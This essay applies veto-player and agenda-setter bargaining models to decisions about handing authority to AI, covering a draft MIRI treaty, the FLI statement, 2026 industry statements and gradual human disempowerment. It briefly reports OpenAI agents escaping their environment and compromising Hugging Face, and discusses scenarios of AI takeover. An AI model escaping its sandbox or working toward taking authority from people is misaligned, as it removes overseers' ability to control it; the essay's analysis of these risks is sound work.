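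They use this reasoning to explain why a British Conservative government gave many working-class men the vote in 1867. Some historians see the Second Reform Act as an early concession that put off further reform for nearly 20 years. In 1969 left-wing Labour politicians who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat their own government's plan to weaken it. Their leader, Michael Foot, worried that a reformed chamber would have more legitimacy and last longer. These cases suggest that politicians do think about future fallbacks. But rejecting a partial reform in the hope of a fuller one is a gamble, and after the 1969 defeat most hereditary peers kept their seats in the Lords for another 30 years.

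The veto player in the childcare example considers only the current policy. A veto player that looks ahead may accept a policy it likes less than the status quo, for fear that refusing will lead to a worse change later. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that looking ahead can leave the veto player worse off, because the setter knows about this fear and can ask for more.

### Decisions that end the bargaining

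All of these calculations depend on there being another vote. When a decision is permanent, nobody has to worry about how it will affect future bargaining positions, and this can make the agenda setter much more powerful.

In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2010) give an example in which a chair and two members divide ten indivisible units of benefit. The chair starts with three units, the first member with three and the second with four. The chair makes every proposal and needs one other vote. If the decision is final, the chair proposes seven for itself, three for the first member and none for the second. The first member agrees because it loses nothing.

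If the chair can reopen the division at any time, the first member should refuse an offer that leaves the second member with nothing, because the chair could then propose to keep all ten units and the second member would have no reason to object. The first member therefore protects the second member's share to protect its own. The chair can get only four units, leaving three for each of the others.

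This chair has no deadline, unlike the regional office in Ali and colleagues' model, and would be better off if it could promise never to reconsider. Diermeier and Fong conclude that setters have more power over decisions that are hard to reverse, such as joining a currency union or invading another country, than over taxes and welfare programmes. By this reasoning, a permanent AI succession would give voters less reason to defend one another's interests than a series of reversible transfers would.

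Permanence also makes it more valuable to learn about an option before choosing it. Suppose a society can hand power permanently to an AI successor, which has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. A good successor is worth 10, a bad one is worth −20, and keeping the fallback is worth zero. Handing over now is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

The society could instead wait one period, which would lower its payoff by 1, and find out whether the successor is good. It would then reject a bad one. A single decision-maker would always accept a good one, so waiting would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. Economists call the value of being able to act on later information an option value.

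But a group may reject a successor that it has found to be good. If r is the probability that a good successor wins approval, waiting is worth

0.7 × r × 10 − 1 = 7r − 1.

This exceeds the value of acting now only if r is greater than 2/7, or about 29%.

| Chance that a good successor wins approval (r) | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | Wait |
| 50% | 2.5 | Wait |
| 2/7 | 1 | Either |
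| 20% | 0.4 | Act now |
| 0% | −1 | Act now |

Waiting saves the society an expected loss of 6 from a bad successor. But the society loses 1 by waiting, and an expected 7(1 − r) because it may turn down a good successor. The value of waiting therefore depends on who can block the decision later, as well as on how much the society will learn.

Suppose that each veto player independently has an 80% chance of approving a good successor. With five veto players, r is about 33%, and waiting is slightly better than acting now. With six, r falls to about 26%, and acting now is better. In practice, their decisions would not be independent. If a good successor was good for everyone and the evidence convinced everyone, r would be close to 100% regardless of the number of veto players. It would be lower if some parties expected to lose, distrusted the evidence or held out for a better deal.

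The threshold of 2/7 also depends on the stakes. If a bad successor were worth −200 instead of −20, acting now would be worth −53, so the society would either wait or never hand over power. Waiting would be better as long as r was above 1/7.

The example also assumes that the society never approves a successor it knows is bad. If a bad successor would instead win approval with probability b, waiting would be worth 7r − 6b − 1. If every successor would win approval, good or bad, waiting would be worth zero because the decision would not depend on what the society had learned, and the society would do better to act now.

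### Waiting under different voting rules

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies a group that can adopt a permanent project now or vote on it again in the next period. In the main case, each voter has an even chance of gaining 1 from the project in each period, and everyone pays a cost c per period while it lasts. Voters know whether they would gain in the current period but not in the next. The project needs the same share of votes in both periods.

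With a very large electorate, about half the voters will gain in the next period, so a simple majority will approve the project about half the time and a two-thirds majority almost never will. The table shows what voters can expect from a cheap project and an expensive one.

| | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting now, for someone who gains in this period | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Adopting now, for someone who doesn't gain in this period | 0.1 | −1.1 |
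| Waiting, under simple majority rule | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Waiting, under a two-thirds rule | About 0 | About 0 |

The cheap project is good for the average voter, and a higher voting threshold makes its immediate approval more likely. Under simple majority rule, people who don't gain from it in this period would rather wait, because they expect a payoff of 0.15 from waiting and 0.1 from adopting it now. Under a two-thirds rule, they know the project will probably fail later, so they vote for it now and it passes unanimously.

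The expensive project is bad for the average voter, and even those who gain from it in this period expect to lose overall. Yet under simple majority rule they vote for it, because if they wait, a later majority may impose it on them without the gain they can have now. Adopting it immediately takes the decision away from that majority. Under a two-thirds rule they have little to fear from a later vote, so they reject the project.

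A threshold above half therefore improves the first vote on both kinds of project, though it can also block good projects later. Messner and Polborn calculate that, if costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best threshold is between 7/11 and 2/3 of the votes. Simple majority rule would be best if the group had to make a final decision in the first period, but it is the worst rule, worse even than unanimity, when the group can wait.

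The option to wait can harm a group, though it can't harm a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Messner and Polborn show that, with more than five voters and evenly spread costs, the average voter would be better off if the group had to decide immediately, even when each procedure uses its best voting rule. If the group keeps the same voting rule either way, the option to wait lowers the average payoff for voting thresholds up to about three-quarters and raises it for thresholds above 13/16.

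These results don't require the project to be completely permanent. If the group has up to an even chance of being able to undo the project at no cost, the best threshold is still between 7/11 and 3/4, at least in groups of 31 or more. But the model is about voters who learn how a project will affect them personally. It applies less well to a successor that would be good or bad for everyone, where better information would lead voters to agree. Messner and Polborn also rule out payments between voters, which winners could use to compensate losers.

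### When people learn only by trying

Messner and Polborn's voters learn while they wait, but the effects of some policies can be learned only by trying them. Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2010) models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy and a risky reform that will benefit some people and harm others, without knowing at first who they are. The group can return to the safe policy at any time if enough members vote for it.

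Strulovici identifies two risks that a person deciding alone would not face. In the "loser trap", those who benefit from a reform gain enough votes to keep it, and those it harms can't escape it. In "winner frustration", those who benefit are too few to keep the reform, and the others abandon it.

Suppose three business partners each earn £100,000 a year. They can try a reform that would give each of them an even chance of earning £120,000 or nothing. A very short trial would reveal who gains, and the partners would then decide by majority vote whether to keep the reform.

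Someone deciding alone would run the trial, keep the reform if it paid £120,000 and otherwise go back to £100,000, for an average of £110,000. Under majority rule, each partner has a 37.5% chance of earning £120,000, a 12.5% chance of being stuck with nothing, and a 50% chance of returning to £100,000. The average is £95,000, so all three vote against the trial, even though it is free and any two of them could reverse the reform.

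If keeping the reform required unanimity, no partner could be held to it against their will. The reform would survive only one time in eight, but the average would rise to £102,500, and the partners would run the trial. In this example, the right to block the reform later makes the partners more willing to try it.

In Strulovici's main model, groups always try reforms less than would be best for their members as a whole. Very large groups behave as if they could learn nothing useful from a trial, because each person has almost no influence over what happens afterwards. Unanimity ensures that the option to experiment never has a negative value, but it isn't always the best rule because it also ends many reforms that benefit nearly everyone. When the news from a trial consists of disasters instead of successes, a group may continue the trial for too long, because members who haven't yet suffered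 ignore the losses of those who have.

Strulovici shows that in the main model the best result comes from raising the vote threshold for continuing the reform on a schedule set in advance; no fixed threshold works best in every case. Early in the trial, a few known beneficiaries are enough to justify more time. A worthwhile reform should produce more of them as the trial goes on, so it should need more votes to survive.

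Laboratory evidence is less favourable to such carefully designed rules. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) tested a simple version in which the theoretically best rule prevented groups from voting midway through a trial. Groups using simple majority rule did better.

Vetoes can also prevent useful trials. Bowen and Anesi, in *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, find that under any voting rule without veto players, even a small amount of redistribution can allow the best amount of experimentation. With veto players, there must be enough redistribution to make a trial acceptable to each of them. In the partnership, for example, two partners who gained from the reform might have to share their earnings with the third.

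A trial of AI rule could create a loser trap even if the agreement allowed people to end it. Strulovici notes that the beneficiaries of a reform may use their gains to gain political influence, which would make the reform easier to keep just when keeping it should require more support. If AI systems or their owners gained influence during a trial, the people it harmed might no longer have the power to stop it. Anyone who foresaw this would have reason to vote against the trial, even if they thought AI rule would probably be good for them.

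## A decision on AI succession with a human-led world as the fallback

In this example, three groups of countries negotiate over how much final authority to give AI systems, and humans stay in charge if the groups can't agree. The possible outcomes run from 0, a fully human-led world, to 100, where AI systems hold all final authority. At 10, AI systems might make the final decisions on interest rates and air traffic control. At 30 they might also set public budgets, and at 70 they might decide almost everything except war and constitutional change. The groups' ideal points are 10, 30 and 70, and each group judges an outcome only by how close it is to the group's own ideal point.

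With a reversion point of 0, a group accepts anything up to twice its ideal point. The group at 10 accepts up to 20, the group at 30 accepts up to 60, and the group at 70 accepts the whole scale.

| Who makes the proposal | Outcome if all three must agree | Outcome if two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| The group at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The group at 30 | 20 | 30 |
| The group at 70 | 20 | 60 |

If all three must agree, nothing above 20 can pass, whoever makes the proposal. If two are enough, the group at 70 can propose 60, the most the group at 30 will accept, and pass it without the group at 10.

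An outcome of 20 would probably not be AI succession, because humans would keep final authority over most large decisions. An outcome of 60 might be, if people could no longer overrule the AI systems in practice.

A proposer can reach 100 only if the parties whose consent is needed have ideal points of at least 50, because only they are at least as close to 100 as to 0. In a worldwide referendum, at least half the voters would have to want AI to hold half or more of all final authority. If the median voter's ideal point were 5, a proposer who wanted 100 could get only 10. So if most people wanted AI to have very little authority, a majority vote could protect a human-led world about as well as a set of vetoes.

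If the group at 10 were at 0 instead, it would reject every change. If all three groups had to agree, nothing could pass, not even a small transfer that the other two both wanted. If two were enough, its opposition would make no difference, and the group at 70 would still get 60.

Negotiators also have a reason to sound more opposed to AI authority than they are. When the group at 70 proposes 20, the group at 10 is as far from its ideal point as it would be with no deal. If it could convince the others that its ideal point was 5, they would offer 10, which is what it wants.

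If the groups agree unanimously on 20, and 20 becomes the next fallback, they cannot move from it, because the group at 10 would veto any increase and the other two would veto a return to 10. Under majority rule, a later proposer could cut 60 back to 10, because the group at 30 prefers 10 to 60. But the cut would take effect only if the AI systems obeyed the vote.

### If there is no stable middle

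The example assumes that the groups can choose any point on the scale and stay there. Several people in the AI industry doubt this, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He considers the other plans he has seen either worse or too unstable to last.

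Suppose this is right and the only choices are 0 and 100. The groups at 10 and 30 both prefer 0, so the proposal fails under either voting rule. Removing the intermediate options favors the fallback here because the group at 70 can no longer offer a compromise. But it can also favor succession. If the groups' ideal points were 10, 55 and 70 and two votes were enough, the group at 70 would get 70 on a continuous scale. With only 0 and 100 on offer, it could get 100, since the group at 55 is slightly closer to 100 than to 0.

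Partial handovers may also be possible but risky. Suppose the groups can choose any point, but every partial handover has the same chance of sliding all the way to 100. Each group judges a gamble by its average distance from its ideal point. If the chance is 10%, an offer of 20 leaves the group at 10 at an average distance of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18,

compared with 10 if it refuses.

| Chance of sliding to 100 | Most that can pass if all three must agree | Most that can pass if two are enough |
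|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 60 |
| 5% | About 16 | About 58 |
| 10% | About 11 | About 56 |
| 20% | Nothing | 50 |
| 50% | Nothing | Nothing |

Once the chance that a partial handover goes further exceeds one in nine, the group at 10 rejects even a handover to 10, its own ideal point. It wants AI to have a little authority, but it votes like a group at 0. Those who want AI to have more authority would therefore gain from convincing cautious parties that a partial handover would stay partial.

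A single scale also leaves out differences between kinds of AI rule. In *AI*, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) illustrates his discussion with a slider that passes through five visions of AI control, including a "Parliament of Angels" and a "Night Watchman". Someone might accept a parliament of AI systems but not a single AI ruler, even if both had the same powers. That person's preferences wouldn't be single-peaked on a scale that measured only how much authority AI had, and the formula above wouldn't predict their vote.

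### A draft treaty with two veto players

Before deciding how much authority to give a superintelligence, governments would have to decide whether to let anyone build one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt until superintelligence can be developed safely, which might take decades, and they acknowledge that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist.

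The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations are legal under supervision. An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general handles the details.

| Decision | Agreement needed | Result without it |
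|---|---|---|
| New policy by the Executive Council | Both countries | The existing rules stay |
| Change to a technical rule by the technical body | No veto from either country | The existing rule stays |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Both countries | The change lapses |
| Supervised training run | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | The run doesn't start |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Both countries | No inspection |

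While the ban is in force, either country can preserve it alone. If the United States were at 30 on the scale and China at 10, they could not agree to anything above 20, and if either were at 0, they could not agree to any handover. The inspectors' rule is just as strict for individual projects, because a single refusal stops a training run.

The technical body's decisions stand unless the United States or China vetoes them, so a government that pays little attention may let changes through. The body can raise the limits on training as well as lower them, and can allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. It is therefore an agenda setter that can make many small proposals, though either government can veto them if it is watching closely.

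In an emergency, the director-general can change certain limits immediately, without first asking the United States or China. Suppose researchers find a much more efficient way to train AI, and the director-general cuts the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³. If either government refuses to approve the cut within 30 days, the limit goes back to 10²⁴ even if the danger remains, so a veto here weakens the ban. The draft's article on these powers doesn't stop the director-general from reissuing a lapsed change, which could mean a new emergency order every month.

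Even a limit that nobody changes may weaken over time, just as inflation eroded the US minimum wage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. To prevent this, the draft would also ban research into more efficient training, but that ban is harder to verify than a limit on computing power.

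The veto over inspections is a problem because a country suspected of breaking the treaty may hold it. If American intelligence found signs of a secret project in China, China could block the inspection. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, since the Council's decisions need consensus.

The draft offers two ways around this. Each country keeps its own intelligence effort, and any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project may take "protective actions" as a last resort. These include cyberattacks and military strikes, and don't need the Council's prior approval. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block any criticism of its own actions. Either country could therefore act alone to stop a superintelligence project, but not to authorise one.

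A refusal to agree could also damage the treaty's institutions. The Executive Council appoints the director-general for four years, and Article III names nobody to take over if the two countries can't agree on a successor. Either country could leave the post empty by refusing to agree, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, and nobody would be in office to make emergency changes.

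Other countries can join the treaty and recommend changes, but they get no vote unless the Council admits them as members. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty will be easier to adapt if few parties have to agree, as veto-player theory implies. This disadvantages everyone without a seat on the Council. For example, a country without a seat that wanted no AI authority at all couldn't stop the United States and China from lifting the ban together.

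### Two conditions without a judge

The best-known public call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

This decision rule gives scientists and the public a veto each, with the prohibition as the fallback. But it leaves open who decides whether each condition is met. Suppose 80% of AI researchers are satisfied that superintelligence would be safe, and 55% of the public are in favour. A judge who required 75% of researchers and a simple majority of the public would lift the ban, while one who required 90% of researchers and two-thirds of the public would keep it.

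Whoever chose the thresholds would therefore have much of the power, and would also have to decide which scientists and which public to ask. In the institute's own poll, which covered only Americans, 64% thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A worldwide poll, or a rule requiring a majority in every country, might give a different answer.

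Leaving these questions open probably made the statement easier to sign. Its supporters include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People with such different politics can agree on a ban more easily than on who should have the power to end it. Supporters also differ over what they are asking for. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and says it is not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense.

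The word "controllably" also limits what the statement would permit once its conditions are met. Scientists could agree that people would be able to control a superintelligence, and the public could agree to build it, without anyone agreeing to give up that control. A permanent handover of authority would seem to need a separate decision, and the statement has no rule for making that decision.

### What people said in November 2026

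In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued about whether AI should ever take over. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe.

This view belongs in the upper part of the scale, but it is hard to place more exactly. "In many cases" could mean 40 or 90, and Mills relied on unnamed people who knew of the internal discussions. The view also combines a prediction with a preference, and an ideal point represents only the preference.

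People often expect AI succession without thinking it would be good. In a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as attributing this consensus to a shared sense that the outcome is inevitable, not to a belief that it is good.

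In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts talking to an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought this one much better than everyone dying. His ideal point might be close to 0, yet he might still vote for AI rule if he believed that humans were going to lose control anyway.

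Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted this. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his argument that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

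Amodei's stated position is therefore at or near 0, since AI can do nearly all the work in a human-led world. But in February 2026 he said that people would want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI, and some of those decisions are hard to classify. An AI that brakes a car to avoid a child is performing a task, but one that decides which patients receive a scarce organ is exercising a small amount of authority, particularly if no doctor can overrule it. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even where AI would make better decisions.

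Some critics don't believe Amodei's denial that he supports an AI handover. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests such support, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Wang and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both put themselves at 0. Wang wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and that AI should give all humans more agency. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender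 humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Altman's limits concern how intelligent AI becomes, not how much authority it has. He wants to raise the limits as safety measures improve and people become more capable. This suggests that, unlike Mowshowitz, he sees a stable middle ground, and that he would accept very capable AI as long as people could still control it. Companies that all want humans in charge could therefore disagree about which systems are safe to build.

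In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping also agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 goes further, calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Taken literally, the initiative puts China at 0. The nuclear agreement is weaker evidence of the American position, because a government could keep it while letting AI run the economy.

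"Human control" also does not specify which humans. A world in which one ruler commanded every AI system would be at 0 on the scale, and so would a world of democracies. Two governments could both insist on human control even if each feared being ruled by the other more than being ruled by an AI.

### Who could block and who could propose

Amodei, Wang and Altman all oppose handing society over to AI, but none of them has a veto over the others. A company can refuse to build a system but can't stop a rival from building one. If each of them did have a veto, and they meant what they said, AI could get little or no authority. Altman and Brockman want every leading company to make the same commitment as OpenAI, which shows the limits of making it alone.

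Anthropic's recent steps have the same limitation, because they don't slow any other company. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

The companies have more power as proposers. They decide which AI systems exist, what those systems can do and which decisions they offer to take over. Customers and governments can refuse a system, but they can't easily demand one that nobody has built. MIRI's treaty would remove much of this power, because the companies would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run of more than 10²² operations.

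It is also hard to know what the companies want. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". His critics make a similar complaint about him. According to Williams, the public strongly dislikes the idea of a handover, so executives have good reason to reject it publicly whatever they think privately. As with the costly proposals in Lupia's experiments, a company's sacrifices to keep humans in control are better evidence of its aims than its chief executive's statements. A six-week delay is a sacrifice, but it shows concern about safety and not necessarily opposition to an eventual handover.

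Governments are better able to block a handover, at least within their own borders, and voters can push them to do it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, has argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots. If an elected government put the question to its citizens, and most of them wanted AI to have almost no authority, no proposer could win approval for more than a small transfer of authority.

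But a national veto protects the rest of the world only if a handover needs every country's consent. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto over lifting the ban for everyone. Without a treaty, each can regulate only the companies within its reach. Suppose one of the three groups of countries could hand authority to AI on its own and, in practice, bind the other two. The group at 70 would then get 70, although the group at 10 would have refused anything above 20 and the group at 30 anything above 60.

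## Whether a human-led world is what follows from no agreement

In the negotiation between the three groups of countries, humans stayed in charge whenever the talks failed, because the example put the reversion point at 0. No law or treaty guarantees that outcome. If real talks on AI succession failed, companies could keep building more capable AI systems, and customers and governments could keep handing work and decisions to those systems. Some researchers expect this to end in a form of AI rule that nobody voted for.

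### How authority could pass to AI without a decision

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues called this process "gradual disempowerment". They argue that institutions serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their labour. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and a company needs staff. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. He said democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies.

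Once AI can do the same work more cheaply, this need disappears and competition starts to work against human control, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. Suppose one welfare office has an official check every decision its AI system recommends, while the office in the next city lets its system decide alone. The second office is faster and cheaper, so the first comes under pressure to drop the checks, or its officials start approving whatever the system recommends. Companies that automate also grow richer and can use the money to lobby for laws that allow more automation.

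Duvenaud expects voters to like the early stages, because services will get cheaper and politicians who take advice from AI will represent them better. He thinks politicians will later promise human oversight but fail to deliver it, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible end state in which people are numerous and prosperous and still hold formal authority, but have lost all effective influence and any realistic way to regain it. Such a world would be close to 100 on the scale of AI authority, even if it were still at 0 under its constitution.

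### Would people really lose control?

One objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, accepts that wages would disappear but points out that profits would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn income, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He concedes that property rights might hold, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his case.

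The notes also discuss whether the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power. Honest AI systems that did what these people wanted would warn them of what was coming, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power as much more likely than everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI. They put the chance of the second outcome at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend.

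This is a serious objection to the claim that all humans would lose authority, but even if it is right, most of them still would. If 30 people commanded every AI system, somebody who voted against AI succession to keep a say in the future would not get one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often led people to organise and resist. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to make the course of events branch, reverse or change abruptly, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

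Duvenaud expects protest and thinks it could make matters worse. If a third of the population had no job and plenty of time to block roads, a government might restrict civil liberties to keep the state working. Resistance could also slow AI in one country while others went ahead. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt any confident forecast, including one that humans will stay in charge.

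### The three groups with a fallback of 90

Suppose that without an agreement the race would take the world to 90, where AI systems decide almost everything. The groups still want 10, 30 and 70. The groups at 10 and 30 now accept anything below 90, because any reduction brings them closer to what they want. The group at 70 is only 20 away from the fallback, so it rejects anything below 50.

| Who makes the proposal | All must agree, fallback 0 | All must agree, fallback 90 | Two are enough, fallback 0 | Two are enough, fallback 90 |
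|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group at 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| The group at 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| The group at 70 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

If all three must agree, only outcomes from 50 to 90 can pass. With a fallback of 0, the group at 10 could limit the others to 20 at most. With a fallback of 90, the group at 70 has that advantage, because it is now closest to the fallback. The group at 10 still has its veto, but using it would produce the outcome it likes least.

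The vetoes now work against human rule. When the group at 10 makes the proposal, the result is 50 if all three groups must agree and 10 if two are enough. If a fourth group at 95 also had a veto, nothing could pass and the fallback would leave AI with 90. Anyone who wants humans to stay in charge should therefore find out what the fallback is before asking for a veto.

In practice nobody knows what the fallback is. Suppose all three groups think that failure to agree leads to 90 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. If each group judges this gamble by its average distance from the group's ideal point, the outcomes that can pass under unanimity run from 50p to 20 + 70p.

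| Chance that failure leads to 90 | Outcomes that can pass | Outcome if the group at 10 proposes | Outcome if the group at 70 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 to 34 | 10 | 34 |
| 40% | 20 to 48 | 20 | 48 |
| 60% | 30 to 62 | 30 | 62 |
| 80% | 40 to 76 | 40 | 70 |
| 100% | 50 to 90 | 50 | 70 |

With even a 40% chance of 90, the group at 70 can get 48 instead of 20, because the cautious groups will concede that much to avoid the risk of something worse.

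### What AI developers did in 2026

The events of 2026 are better evidence on whether developers would keep racing than on where the race would end. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

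That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The companies may want less restraint than their appeals suggest. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

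Some developers did pause on their own. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development in August, after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks did not follow an incident. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

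So developers don't race at full speed whatever the danger. But the pauses were short, and forecasters expect Anthropic's steps to have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new AI models for AI research delays superintelligence by 37 days. They estimated that the 60-day wait Amodei wants for the industry would delay it by only 126 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good.

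Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

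The closest thing to an agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

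Without a stronger agreement, the race would probably continue, with occasional pauses. It is much less certain that the race would lead to 90. That would depend on whether people could keep control of the systems and whether they resisted giving them authority. But treating a human-led world as the reversion point assumes that the chance is close to zero, which would be hard to justify.

### How a changing world wears down a veto

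Even if humans began with exactly the arrangement they wanted, it might not last. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin 2016) extends the setter model to a changing world. A proposer repeatedly makes offers to a voter who can veto them. Each policy has a position, on which the two disagree, and a quality, which both want to be high. Quality falls steadily until they pass a new law, because a policy fits the world less well as the world changes.

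Suppose a legislature wants AI authority to stay at its current level of 10, and a proposer wants 70. In the ordinary setter model, nothing could change. But as AI spreads, courts can't keep up with disputes between automated companies, and taxes on wages bring in less money. Both sides suffer, so the proposer offers a law that fixes these problems and also gives AI slightly more authority. The legislature accepts if it dislikes the extra authority no more than leaving the problems alone.

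Suppose the legislature's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from 10, and each year without repairs bothers it as much as a move from 10 to 20. AI authority after t years is then 10 + 10√t, until it reaches the proposer's ideal point.

| Years | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

To an outsider, the legislature would seem to concede for no reason, because each new law repairs the damage before anyone notices it. Looking ahead doesn't help the legislature. If it refused every offer, the problems would accumulate until it preferred even 70 to leaving them alone. The proposer knows this, so the threat to hold out isn't credible. Callander and Martin show that both sides would do better with one fixed compromise than with these gradual concessions, but neither side can hold the other to it.

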